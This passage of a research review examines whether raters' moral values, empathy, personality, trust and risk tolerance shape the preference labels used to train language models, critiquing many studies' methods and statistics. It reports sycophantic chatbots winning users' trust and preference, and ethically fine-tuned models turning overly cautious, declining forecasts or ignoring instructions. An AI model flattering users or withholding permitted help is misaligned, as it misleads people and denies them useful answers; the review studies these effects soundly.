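| Tradition over excitement | Economic harm | −0.021 |
| Empathy and moral concern | Social cohesion | −0.019 |
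| Empathy and moral concern | Harm to liberty | −0.018 |

Two prompts might seem equally harmful to the average rater, though one is two standard deviations higher on sexual content and the other is two standard deviations higher on harm to children. A rater one standard deviation higher on the authority factor would rate the sexual prompt 0.072 standard deviations more harmful and the prompt about children 0.066 less harmful, changing the gap between them by about 0.14. That is nearly as large as the shift from all 13 variables together, but it requires prompts that differ sharply on these two features. Across all the ratings, a model with prompt features, rater variables and their interactions explained about 30% of the variance, compared with 27% for prompt features alone.

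Some of the interactions may be due to chance. The 13 rater variables and 62 content features form 806 possible pairs, so a few small effects will look significant even if none exists. Some effects also run in a direction that is hard to explain. For example, people who value authority worry less about harm to children.

Scoring a prompt is also different from choosing a response. A rater who finds a question dangerous might prefer a refusal to a full answer, or a careful answer to a refusal that sends the user elsewhere. Li and colleagues used prompts because safety filters usually screen prompts, and because short items let them collect more ratings per person. The questionnaires could also have influenced the ratings, since participants spent the first part of the session thinking about their own moral values.

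### Empathy and choices between responses

In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) collected the kind of choices used as preference labels. About 200 people, most of them British, read emotional dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you have little yourself. They made more than 1,300 comparisons between pairs of responses from nine language models, choosing the better response each time. They also filled in the Basic Empathy Scale, which separates cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how other people see things, from affective empathy, the tendency to share their emotions.

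The researchers split the raters at the median empathy score and ranked the models separately for each half. Llama-3-70B ranked fifth with all raters combined but in the top two with the more empathic half. The less empathic raters put Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Raters called Llama's responses emotionally intelligent in 82% of comparisons and Qwen's in 58%, which fits the idea that empathic people prefer responses that seem to show an understanding of feelings.

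It is less clear what the empathic raters were responding to. Llama-3-70B used the fewest emotional words of the nine models in Wang and colleagues' count, but in the example they print, nearly half of its answer tells the user that their feelings are valid before it gives any advice. The models also differed in how confident they sounded and how directly they gave advice. Wang and colleagues measured the trait in the earlier formula, but many features of the response varied at once, so a developer could not use the result to predict how empathic raters would label two answers from the same model.

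The rankings are also uncertain. The researchers compared eight models with a single reference model. If the eight appeared equally often, each half of the raters judged each one only about 80 times. A win rate near one half then has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points, so two groups with the same preferences could easily differ by 10 points. When models are close in quality, a difference of that size is enough to move a model several places. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the differences in rank between the groups were larger than chance would produce.

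The analysis also doesn't separate empathy from gender. Women scored higher than men on both kinds of empathy, so the more empathic half probably contained more women, and some of the difference between the halves may come from something else that distinguishes the sexes. Splitting raters at the median also loses information, because it treats a rater just above the median the same as the most empathic one. For a normally distributed trait, this lowers a correlation by about a fifth.

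The American raters in Wang and colleagues' study scored higher on empathy than the British, averaging 3.11 against 2.89 on cognitive empathy and 3.18 against 2.94 on affective empathy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the British as the more empathic group, and they cite the higher British ranking of Llama as further support for their explanation. The scores count against that explanation, but only weakly, because the study had just 26 Americans.

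### Personality and response style

Varying one feature of a response at a time would show more clearly what a trait changes. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*. They first analysed three public data sets of preference labels and found that style affected choices differently in each. In one, richer information raised a response's odds of winning by 89%. In another, it had no significant effect, but a more authoritative tone lowered the odds by 11%. Differences between the raters could explain these results, but the data sets contained no information about their personalities.

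The researchers then recruited ten people in the United Kingdom, aged 20 to 30, who used chatbots daily. The participants completed a short questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on trust in language models. They then adjusted the style of a chatbot's answers, choosing among three levels of one feature at a time while the other features stayed fixed. The researchers estimated a trait-by-response interaction for each pair of trait and feature.

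More agreeable participants preferred a more authoritative tone, and more neurotic participants preferred a less authoritative one. Participants with more trust in language models preferred answers with fewer figures of speech. If the results for tone held in larger samples, a pool of unusually agreeable raters could teach a model to sound more authoritative.

Ten people are far too few to establish this. The participants made 600 choices, but only 162 remained after the researchers removed invalid ones. The researchers tested six traits against nine features of style, and 17 of the 54 combinations were significant. That is many more than chance would produce if the choices were independent, but they came from the same ten people. If two of the more agreeable participants happened to like an authoritative tone, their taste could look like an effect of agreeableness. Chevi and colleagues call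 the study preliminary and ask readers to treat the findings with caution.

Synthetic preferences can make such data sets larger, but they cannot show whether open or agreeable people really choose differently. *PACIFIC* (2026) attached Big Five scores to 1,000 synthetic user preferences and to the possible answers to related questions. The scores describe the personality that a preference seems to express, but nobody with that personality had to hold the preference.

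### Personality types and ratings of helpfulness

The largest effects come from a very small study. Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, asked 32 university students to use a chatbot to analyse data, write poems, improve an email and identify a lost city. Half worked with GPT-4 and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which they had. After each task they rated the chatbot's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

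The researchers selected eight students from each of the four types in the Keirsey Temperament Sorter. Rationals, whom the test describes as analytical problem-solvers, rated GPT-4 at 4.3 and Claude at 3.7 on average. Idealists, whom it describes as imaginative and guided by values, rated GPT-4 at 3.6 and Claude at 4.4. Each difference was more than 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for personality research. Across all 32 students, the two models scored almost the same, at 3.87 and 3.85.

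If these differences were real, the mix of raters would determine which model scored higher. GPT-4 would lead by 0.25 points in a pool with three Rationals for every Idealist, and Claude would lead by 0.45 points if the proportions were reversed.

However, no student used both models, so the study did not observe anyone preferring one to the other. Each result compares four students who used GPT-4 with four others who used Claude. If the four Idealists with Claude were generous raters, their generosity would look like a preference for Claude. When each student is counted once, the 95% confidence interval for the Rationals' difference of 1.31 standard deviations runs from about −0.2 to 2.8, which includes zero. Yunusov and colleagues also found that students' written comments matched their ratings, but the comments came from the same few students.

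Another problem is that the Keirsey test condenses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator into four types, although people vary continuously and many fall near a boundary. Two students with almost identical answers can therefore end up as different types. Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge that the Big Five is more precise, but say that it would have needed a much larger sample to form balanced groups. A Big Five analysis does not need groups, however, because it can use each person's score directly.

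### A larger sample with weaker effects

With many more raters, the links between personality and labels look much weaker. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) recruited 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to label comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Each person read 50 comments and marked which of ten social meanings they saw, such as support, conflict, trust or knowledge sharing. They also answered a ten-question Big Five personality questionnaire.

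Cercas Curry and colleagues correlated each trait with how often a person used each label. More open people used the label for sharing knowledge somewhat more often, and more conscientious people used the label for support more often, but all the correlations were small. The platform a comment came from had the strongest effect on its labels. They conclude that personality significantly predicts labels, but their earlier description of the correlations as exploratory fits the results better.

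These weak results are informative because the sample was large. With 543 people, a correlation of about 0.14 would be significant even after correcting for 60 tests (five traits, each paired with ten meanings, "other" and "none"). Strong links would therefore have been hard to miss, at least between people's overall labelling habits and their traits as measured by this short questionnaire. One of its two agreeableness questions asks whether the person is generally trusting, so it also touches on interpersonal trust, though a single question is a poor measure of a trait.

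The correlations in P1SCO are not directly comparable with the 2.3% for harm ratings, which is a share of the variation in single ratings. They concern how often a person uses a label over 50 comments, which is steadier than any single judgment. A correlation of 0.15 with that frequency would account for about 2% of the differences between people, and for less of the variation in individual labels.

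P1SCO's raters also judged whether a comment expressed support, which is a judgment about what another person meant, not a preference. Two raters could agree that a response is warm but disagree about whether warmth is good. Personality might affect the second judgment more than the first, but P1SCO has no data on the second.

### Predicting another person's choices

If traits strongly shaped preferences, people with similar traits should be good at predicting each other's choices. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this. Eleven Americans held 200 conversations with chatbots about subjects such as money, family and politics, and compared alternative responses at each turn. Three people then read seven of these conversations and tried to predict which responses the original participants had preferred.

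The three people predicted between 50% and 72% of the choices correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Similarity in personality, wellbeing or demographic background did not consistently make their predictions more accurate. Such a small sample can establish little. On a related task, sharing a participant's gender had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy when two people made predictions, but the correlation fell to 0.40 and was no longer significant when a third joined.

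Traits could still have an effect, because the analysis had only 21 combinations of predictor and conversation, and only 14 with full personality scores, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. Predicting someone's preference also takes skill, not just similarity. A cautious person may be good at guessing what a bold person would like, and two cautious people may be bad at guessing each other's choices even though caution affects both in the same way.

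Lubrano and colleagues also gave language models the participants' psychological profiles and their mood before the conversation. This did not help most models predict the participants' answers better overall. Either the profiles contained little useful information about preferences, or the models could not use it.

One of the three people had taken part in the original study, and one of the seven conversations was their own. When asked weeks later to reproduce their choices from it, they matched only 60%. This is one person and one conversation, but if the result is typical, no personality measure could predict individual choices very well, because the choices change from one occasion to the next.

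## Evidence on trust

Raters who trust readily might be more likely to believe a false statement and choose the response that contains it, so a trusting temperament could plausibly affect preference labels. But nearly all the evidence is about trust in AI. Searches of research preprints found no study that compared raters' general trust in other people with their preference labels, whether the responses were flattering, persuasive or unsourced. Those searches may have missed a study published in a psychology or medical journal.

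### Checking figures from an AI

In the largest relevant experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong.

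The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight conditions, which varied in three ways. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error, while the rest only had to flag it. Half saw only correct figures in the first three tables, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted toward participants' scores. Four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. Undercorrection is the share of wrong figures that a participant accepted, and overcorrection is the share of correct figures that they flagged. Someone who accepted two of the four wrong figures and flagged one of the three correct ones would have an undercorrection rate of 50%, an overcorrection rate of 33% and an accuracy of 57% (four of the seven tables judged correctly).

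A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with less favourable attitudes flagged more figures, including more correct ones, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The link between favourable attitudes and missed errors remained when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. In the preprint, they called this "dangerous overreliance". In the abstract of *Bias in the Loop* published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, they wrote only that participants with more favourable attitudes accepted incorrect suggestions more often.

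The experimental changes mattered less. Participants flagged fewer figures when they had to type in a correction, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. People who had just seen wrong figures in the first three tables were about as likely to accept the next figure as people who had seen three correct ones. They may already have held firm views about AI, or they may have checked each table separately.

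### Scepticism or skill

Beck and colleagues could assign participants to conditions, but they could not assign participants' attitudes to AI. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as being more used to reading tables, and the analysis did not adjust for such differences. The study also had no group that worked without the AI's suggestions, so it is hard to tell whether sceptics relied less on the AI or were better at the task.

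Sceptics also overcorrected more, which suggests that part of the difference came from their being readier to flag any figure. This helped because most of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 10 percentage points more likely than an enthusiast to flag any figure, right or wrong. Over the seven tables, the sceptic catches 0.4 more errors on average and flags 0.3 more correct figures, which raises accuracy by about 1.4 points. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, the same habit would have lowered accuracy by 8 points. The finding that sceptics are more accurate may therefore not hold for a model that is usually right.

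Preference labels also differ from this task because raters compare two responses, usually both from a model. If trust in AI makes both equally more believable, its effect cancels out, just as severity does. Trust can change the label only when it helps one response more than the other.

For example, one response might give the right date for a treaty, while the other gives a wrong date in better prose. Raters who notice the error choose the accurate response, and raters who miss it choose the well-written one. If, to use invented rates, sceptics notice the error 80% of the time and enthusiasts 60%, the accurate response gets a score advantage of 1.39 from a pool of sceptics and 0.41 from a pool of enthusiasts. If neither response contained an error, the two pools might well agree.

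Beck and colleagues also give a reason to think that ordinary rater pools resemble the enthusiasts. They recruited another 1,554 people who had never taken the survey, because too few of those surveyed returned. These recruits missed errors about as often as the surveyed participants with more favourable attitudes to AI. Unlike the surveyed group, they were not chosen to match American adults in age, sex and ethnicity. Nobody asked them about AI, so we can only guess their attitudes from their behaviour.

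### Trust in politics and judgments of truth

Trust in institutions is closer to the general expectation that people are honest than trust in AI is. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) tested whether trust in institutions affects judgments of truth. They first looked at an existing data set of American workers' judgments of politicians' statements, in which Democrats and Republicans tended to rate statements as more truthful than independents did. They suspected that people who identify with a major party trust politics more, and so believe politicians too readily.

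To test this, the researchers collected new judgments on the same 180 statements and added questionnaires on trust in politics and belief in science. The statements came from two fact-checking sites, 120 from an American one and 60 from an Australian one. Each worker rated the truthfulness of a small selection on a five-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings and the experts' verdicts to three levels (−1, 0 and 1) and measured each worker's average distance from the experts.

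Trust in politics did not significantly predict the size of workers' errors (p = 0.020), because the researchers had set a threshold of 0.007 in advance to account for testing seven hypotheses. More trusting workers made slightly smaller errors, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Workers with a stronger belief in science made larger errors, which was also unexpected, and this result did meet the threshold (p = 0.003). However, it appeared only when the analysis included the other traits. The simple correlation between belief in science and error size was negligible, so this is weak evidence for an effect.

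The test was also poorly suited to detecting gullibility because it used the average size of each worker's errors. The set contained equal numbers of statements at each level of truth, so a worker who believed everything, and was wrong about the false statements, would have about the same average error as a worker who doubted everything and was wrong about the true ones. A better test would have measured whether trusting workers rated statements as more truthful than the experts did.

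Workers' feelings about a particular speaker had a clearer effect. The more they liked the person who made a statement, the more they overestimated its truth (correlation 0.25). Attitudes to a specific source may therefore matter more than a general readiness to trust.

Only 302 of the 2,742 participants completed the task. Most of the others left when they reached the first statement, and some failed quality checks. If patient or trusting people were more likely to stay, the study would have missed much of the variation in those traits.

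### Changing what raters believe about a system

None of these studies could assign people a level of trust. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) came closer by changing what raters believed about a self-driving car. The theory starts with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Raters who think the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road, while those who expect it to make mistakes should prefer the long one, even if both groups have just watched the car drive safely along the cliff.

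Dandekar and colleagues model the effect of trust with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that replaces the usual score of each piece of behaviour with its value if the system goes on to act as the rater expects. In this model, two raters with the same goals and risk tolerance can give opposite labels because they disagree about the system's abilities.

The researchers also proved that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times the rater's error. The proof assumes perfectly consistent labels and a simple system that can follow all of them.

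In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a goal in one corner and two cliff squares along the edge. When the agent never moved at random, labels from simulated raters who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 from raters who believed it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels from raters who knew this gave −7.36, compared with −8.45 from raters who believed it never did. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who believed it never did produced better results than raters who knew the truth.

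The human experiment used videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

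This is good evidence that beliefs about a system can change preference labels, because participants were randomly assigned to the videos. However, neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video. The researchers started with 259 participants but analysed only 46 in each group, mostly because others had failed attention checks. These checks came after the videos, so the videos could have affected who passed. The researchers also kept only answers given with extreme confidence.

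A short video was enough to change this belief, so it is not a stable trait. The experiment shows that instructions and examples can shift labels even when the raters stay the same, and these shifts could hide the effect of a trait or be mistaken for one. It is less clear why the video worked when Beck and colleagues' three wrong figures did not. A crash is obvious, but participants had to find the errors in the tables themselves, and some may never have noticed them.

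The result may also apply better to models that act than to models that only answer. A rater who compares two finished answers about ibuprofen can judge the text itself. But when a model proposes to reorganise someone's files, which plan is better depends partly on how reliably the model would carry it out.

### Personality and trust in AI

Trust in AI is only weakly linked to personality, which limits what findings about trust can reveal about raters' dispositions. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 Americans the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a six-item questionnaire they developed to measure closeness to language models and reliance on them. Among the 521 people who had used a language model, both closeness and reliance correlated with openness and extraversion at between 0.10 and 0.16. These are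 Kendall correlations, which give lower numbers than the more common Pearson measure. On the Pearson scale they would be roughly 0.16 to 0.25, so each trait would account for about 2% to 6% of the differences in trust.

Whether people had used language models mattered far more. Users scored 14.55 on average and non-users 7.42, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. Part of that gap comes from the questions. One asks whether people put a lot of time into improving their prompts, and people who have never written a prompt can hardly agree. Even so, a developer who recruits experienced chatbot users as raters will probably get people with unusually high trust in AI, whatever their personalities.

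The index has a drawback for studying interpersonal trust. In one item, respondents are asked whether they tend to trust language models more than other people. Someone who distrusts people in general might agree without having much faith in the technology, so low trust in people can raise the score for trust in AI.

In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (Sharan and Romano, 2020), 171 volunteers saw four cards and guessed whether a hidden fifth was higher or lower than the fourth. Some received advice that supposedly came from earlier players, others received advice that supposedly came from an AI, and a control group received none. None of the Big Five traits correlated with how often people followed the advice or how much they said they trusted it. People who felt in control of their own lives seemed to follow advice slightly less, but this could easily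 have been chance (p = 0.083).

The game could hardly have detected an effect of personality on behaviour. The advice was random, so a player who ignored it would still have agreed with it five times in ten on average. On average, players agreed with the AI 5.02 times and with the supposed earlier players 4.58 times. The standard deviation across all players who received advice was 1.36, less than the 1.58 expected from coin tosses, so the scores show no sign of lasting differences between people that personality could explain. Each player also had only one kind of adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether people who trust human advice also trust AI advice.

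### Flattering responses

Research on flattery mostly treats trust as a result of the response, not as a trait the rater already had, although people might differ in how sincere they think a compliment is. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in the competence and integrity of a model that took their side. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) uses the same kind of questionnaire about the chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their trust in a deliberately objective chatbot at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

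These results are a problem for studies that measure trust in AI after labelling. Raters who prefer flattering responses might report high trust because the responses have just flattered them. Beck and colleagues avoided this by asking about attitudes a week before the task.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with, a choice that resembles a preference label. They chose the flattering chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

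Almost half of the participants did not choose the flattering chatbot, and a stable trait could be one reason. A trusting person might accept praise as sincere, while a suspicious person might suspect a motive behind it. But a suspicious person might just as easily get little approval from others and enjoy the praise more. Without a measure of participants' trust in people, we cannot tell from their choices which explanation is right.

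*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied how people search for information with chatbots. When participants explained their behaviour, 19 said they trusted chatbots by default, 31 said they distrusted them, and 149 did not mention trust. These remarks concern trust in machines, not in people.

### Why trust in AI is a poor substitute

Even a strong link between trust in AI and labels would be little evidence of how trust in people relates to labels. Suppose that trust in AI had a correlation of 0.3 with how often raters chose unsourced claims, and a correlation of 0.1 with trust in people. If trust in people affected labels only through trust in AI, its correlation with those choices would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. If it also affected them in other ways, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.92 to 0.98. In reality, even the sign of the correlation between the two kinds of trust is uncertain,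 because the surveys disagree.

People also judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One of the fallacious comments argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants told that a person wrote the comments gave the fallacious ones an average of 3.35 out of 5, while those told that an AI wrote them gave 2.53. Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings under every label.

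Another group saw no label and rated the fallacious comments at 2.40, close to the score under the AI label. Believing that a person wrote the comments seems to have made readers more lenient, while the AI label did not make them noticeably stricter. If interpersonal trust affects ratings through this leniency, it may have little effect on raters who know that a machine wrote both responses. This is a guess, because Nahar and colleagues compared labels and did not compare more trusting readers with less trusting ones.

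The preference for human authors does not extend to every task. Sharan and Romano's players reported trusting the AI's advice slightly more than advice from earlier players (2.53 versus 2.16 out of 5). Some said they did not know the earlier players or consider them experts. People may turn to a machine for a calculation and to a person for an argument, and preference labels are collected on both kinds of question.

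### A study that would fill the gap

A direct test would first give raters a full questionnaire on interpersonal trust and separate measures of trust in AI and risk tolerance. At least a week later, the same raters would compare pairs of responses that differed in one feature. In the factory closure example, both responses would give the same cause and date, but only one would name a source. Other pairs would contrast flattery with a neutral tone, or a persuasive false claim with a plain true one. Every rater would see the same pairs, as in Li and colleagues' study of harm ratings, so that differences in the material could not be mistaken for differences between raters.

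Raters would also estimate how likely each response was to be true. Two people might both think an unsourced claim is 70% likely to be true, but only one of them might mind the missing source. Without these estimates, researchers could not tell whether trust had changed what raters believed or how much they cared about evidence. A short test of fact-checking skill would help distinguish trusting raters from careless ones.

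The sample would need to be much larger than in most of the personality studies. Researchers would need about 350 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 between trust and the share of unsourced responses a rater chooses. Each rater would also have to judge many pairs of the same kind. The standard error of a rater's share is about 8 percentage points with 40 pairs and about 16 with ten.

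The researchers could tell half of the raters that people had written the responses and the other half that a model had. If interpersonal trust mattered only when raters thought people had written the responses, its correlation with the labels would disappear in the second group. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.15 from zero would take about 700 raters in each group. Comparing reward models trained separately on labels from the most and least trusting raters would show whether any difference in the labels affected the models' scores.

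## Evidence on risk tolerance

Searches of research papers, which were not exhaustive, found no study that measured raters' risk tolerance separately, for example with the General Risk Question, and then recorded whether the same raters chose cautious or bold responses. The available evidence is indirect and comes from simulated raters, people choosing between lotteries, and language models answering questions about risk.

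Some studies come close to measuring how risk tolerance affects preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which classifies the reasons raters disagree in preference data, lists refusals on safety grounds as a frequent one. Risk tolerance could explain part of this disagreement, but so could politics or different readings of the question. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses an earlier data set in which 184 raters judged offensive tweets and answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy, altruism and traditionalism but not risk tolerance.

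Research on hedged answers has the same gap. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes two experiments that compared hedged and plain answers from language models. Neither experiment measured a trait. In one, first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but left them less willing to act on what the model told them. The closest trait that researchers have measured is a preference for hearing about uncertainty. In an experiment on science news, readers with a strong preference of this kind trusted scientists more when a story disclosed uncertainty. This is the right kind of trait-by-response interaction, but wanting to hear about uncertainty is not the same as avoiding risk, since people who enjoy risk may also want to know the odds.

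### Whether comparisons reveal an attitude to risk

In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) asked whether an agent trained on preferences is "risk-aligned", meaning that it takes on the user's attitude to risk. They designed tests in gridworlds (simulated grids that an agent crosses square by square) and applied them to a well-known 2017 agent that learned from people's choices between short clips of its behaviour. They concluded that such agents have two shortcomings: the learning algorithm does not explicitly account for risk, and the preference labels may contain no information about it.

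Labels can lack information about risk tolerance because each clip shows only one outcome. Suppose raters compare three outcomes: winning nothing, winning £5 and winning £12. Everyone prefers more money, so cautious and risk-tolerant raters give identical labels. They would differ only if asked to choose between £5 for certain and a coin toss that pays £12 or nothing, and raters never make that choice when they compare clips of finished games.

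A rater's choice between two options reveals something about their risk tolerance when each option has several possible outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes an AI travel planner that offers two flights. With a long layover, the journey takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. With a short layover, it takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours with probability 0.6. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the long layover is probably avoiding the chance of a 20-hour journey.

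Comparisons between a chatbot's responses fall somewhere between the clips and the flights. A hedged and a direct answer about ibuprofen both have uncertain consequences, but neither gives the probabilities, so raters have to imagine them. Raters also do not bear the consequences, which may hide some of their caution. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a lottery experiment in which people avoided risk more when the winnings were real than when they were hypothetical. Raising the stakes made people more cautious only when the winnings were real.

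### A model of raters who dislike losses

Researchers have long tried to separate what people value from how they treat risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) infers both from a person's behaviour, and *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preference labels instead of behaviour.

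They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but change how a rater values an uncertain option. A risk-neutral rater multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Tung and colleagues compare this with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose between gambles. In prospect theory, a gain or loss of x has the subjective value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

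and a probability p receives the weight

w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ)

The usual estimates are α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Because γ is below 1 (0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses), people give rare events more weight than their probability warrants.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The slow route is always worth 6. The fast route is worth 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot bumps into someone, which is worth −20. On average the fast route is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so a risk-neutral rater prefers it by 2.5 and chooses it 92% of the time.

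For a rater who follows prospect theory, the gain of 10 has a subjective value of 7.59 and a weight of 0.849. The collision has a value of −31.4 and a weight of 0.119, more than double its true probability. The fast route is then worth about 2.7 and the slow one about 4.8, so this rater chooses the slow route 89% of the time.

A reward model that assumes raters are risk-neutral can fit those labels only by changing the values it assigns to outcomes. If its values for arriving by each route are already correct, only the collision's value can change, and the labels fit best when that value is about −112 instead of −20. The model therefore overestimates how bad collisions are because it doesn't account for the rater's attitude to risk.

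The error can produce wrong decisions elsewhere. Suppose the robot must choose between a certain loss of 15 and a gamble with equal chances of a collision and no loss. The prospect-theory rater would take the gamble, because its subjective value is about −14, compared with −24 for the certain loss. But a reward model that assigns −112 to a collision gives the gamble an expected value of −56, so a robot using that model would take the certain loss.

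Tung and colleagues compared a learner that assumes raters are risk-neutral with one that allows for prospect theory, using a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible move 50 times to find its range of outcomes, and used formulas in place of human raters. When the simulated rater followed prospect theory, the learner that allowed for this chose better moves, and it kept this advantage as the number of labels grew. When the simulated rater was risk-neutral, the risk-neutral learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and leave tests with people to future work. Each simulated rater also had one fixed attitude to risk, whereas a real pool of raters mixes many.

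Prospect theory has also influenced how language models are trained, but without any measurement of raters. *KTO* (2024) introduced a method, inspired by the theory, that learns from responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Two adjustable weights determine how much each kind of response counts, as the formula in *SLIME* (2026) shows. Developers set these weights and can change them when, for example, they have far more undesirable examples than desirable ones, so the weights don't measure how much any rater dislikes losses.

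### Ethical training and caution

The best-known evidence on language models' risk tolerance comes from *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025). They gave 50 models five tests of risk preference, repeating each 100 times. In one, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet everything. Some models did, and others bet nothing.

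The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 178 questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Mistral-7B, which had little prior ethical training, changed the most.

| Test of Mistral-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
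| Investment in a stock fund instead of bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a ten percent rise in ethics scores reduced risk appetite by two to eight percent, depending on the test. An eight percent reduction means betting about $0.81 less of the $10.

That estimate depends heavily on Mistral. Each of the five models answered hundreds of times, but there is only one change in ethics score per model. Mistral went from answering about half of the ethical questions correctly to nearly all of them, while GPT-4o started above 90% and hardly changed. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, so the fine-tuning may have disrupted more than its attitude to risk.

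Ouyang and colleagues argue that the caution is persistent because the model stayed cautious even when told to love risk. The fully tuned Mistral bet nothing whether they told it to be risk-loving, neutral or risk-averse. In the stock-fund test, it invested 3.92 when told to love risk and 3.61 when told to avoid it, while the original model invested 7.23 and 3.56. A model that had become worse at following instructions could also produce these results. Instructions easily reversed the caution of the version tuned only for harmlessness, which bet $9.00 when told to love risk, more than the original model's $8.16.

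The models also read companies' earnings calls and forecast investment on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after full tuning. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution, but "no change" and "no information is provided" both counted as zero, so the tuned model may just have declined more often to make a forecast.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about raters' traits is that it had no raters. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and took the examples from an existing public data set. Nobody measured the risk tolerance of the people who wrote them. If the result is right, a model can become cautious about money after learning to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, even if no cautious person has compared its responses.

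### Passing on a chosen attitude

Preference labels about risk can pass an attitude to risk to a model. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used formulas representing different risk attitudes to generate choices between pairs of lotteries. A moderately risk-averse formula would treat an even chance of $100 or $200 as worth about $141 for certain, less than the average of $150. A strongly risk-seeking formula would value the same gamble at about $179.

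They trained six open models on these choices with direct preference optimisation. The trained models matched the formula's choices in 85% to 98% of new pairs, depending on the model and the formula. Using the formula itself to predict the choices would have matched 94% to almost 100% of them, because they included some random noise. Training the models to imitate the chosen options also worked, but usually less well.

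This supports the third link in the argument, from labels to the trained model, but the conditions were favourable. All the labels in each run reflected a single attitude to risk, and the probabilities in every lottery were given. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the trained models' willingness to take risks differed clearly in finance but much less in health, recreation, ethics and social life. If labels on chatbot responses have similarly narrow effects, raters' caution about medical answers might make a model hedge about medicine without making it cautious in general.

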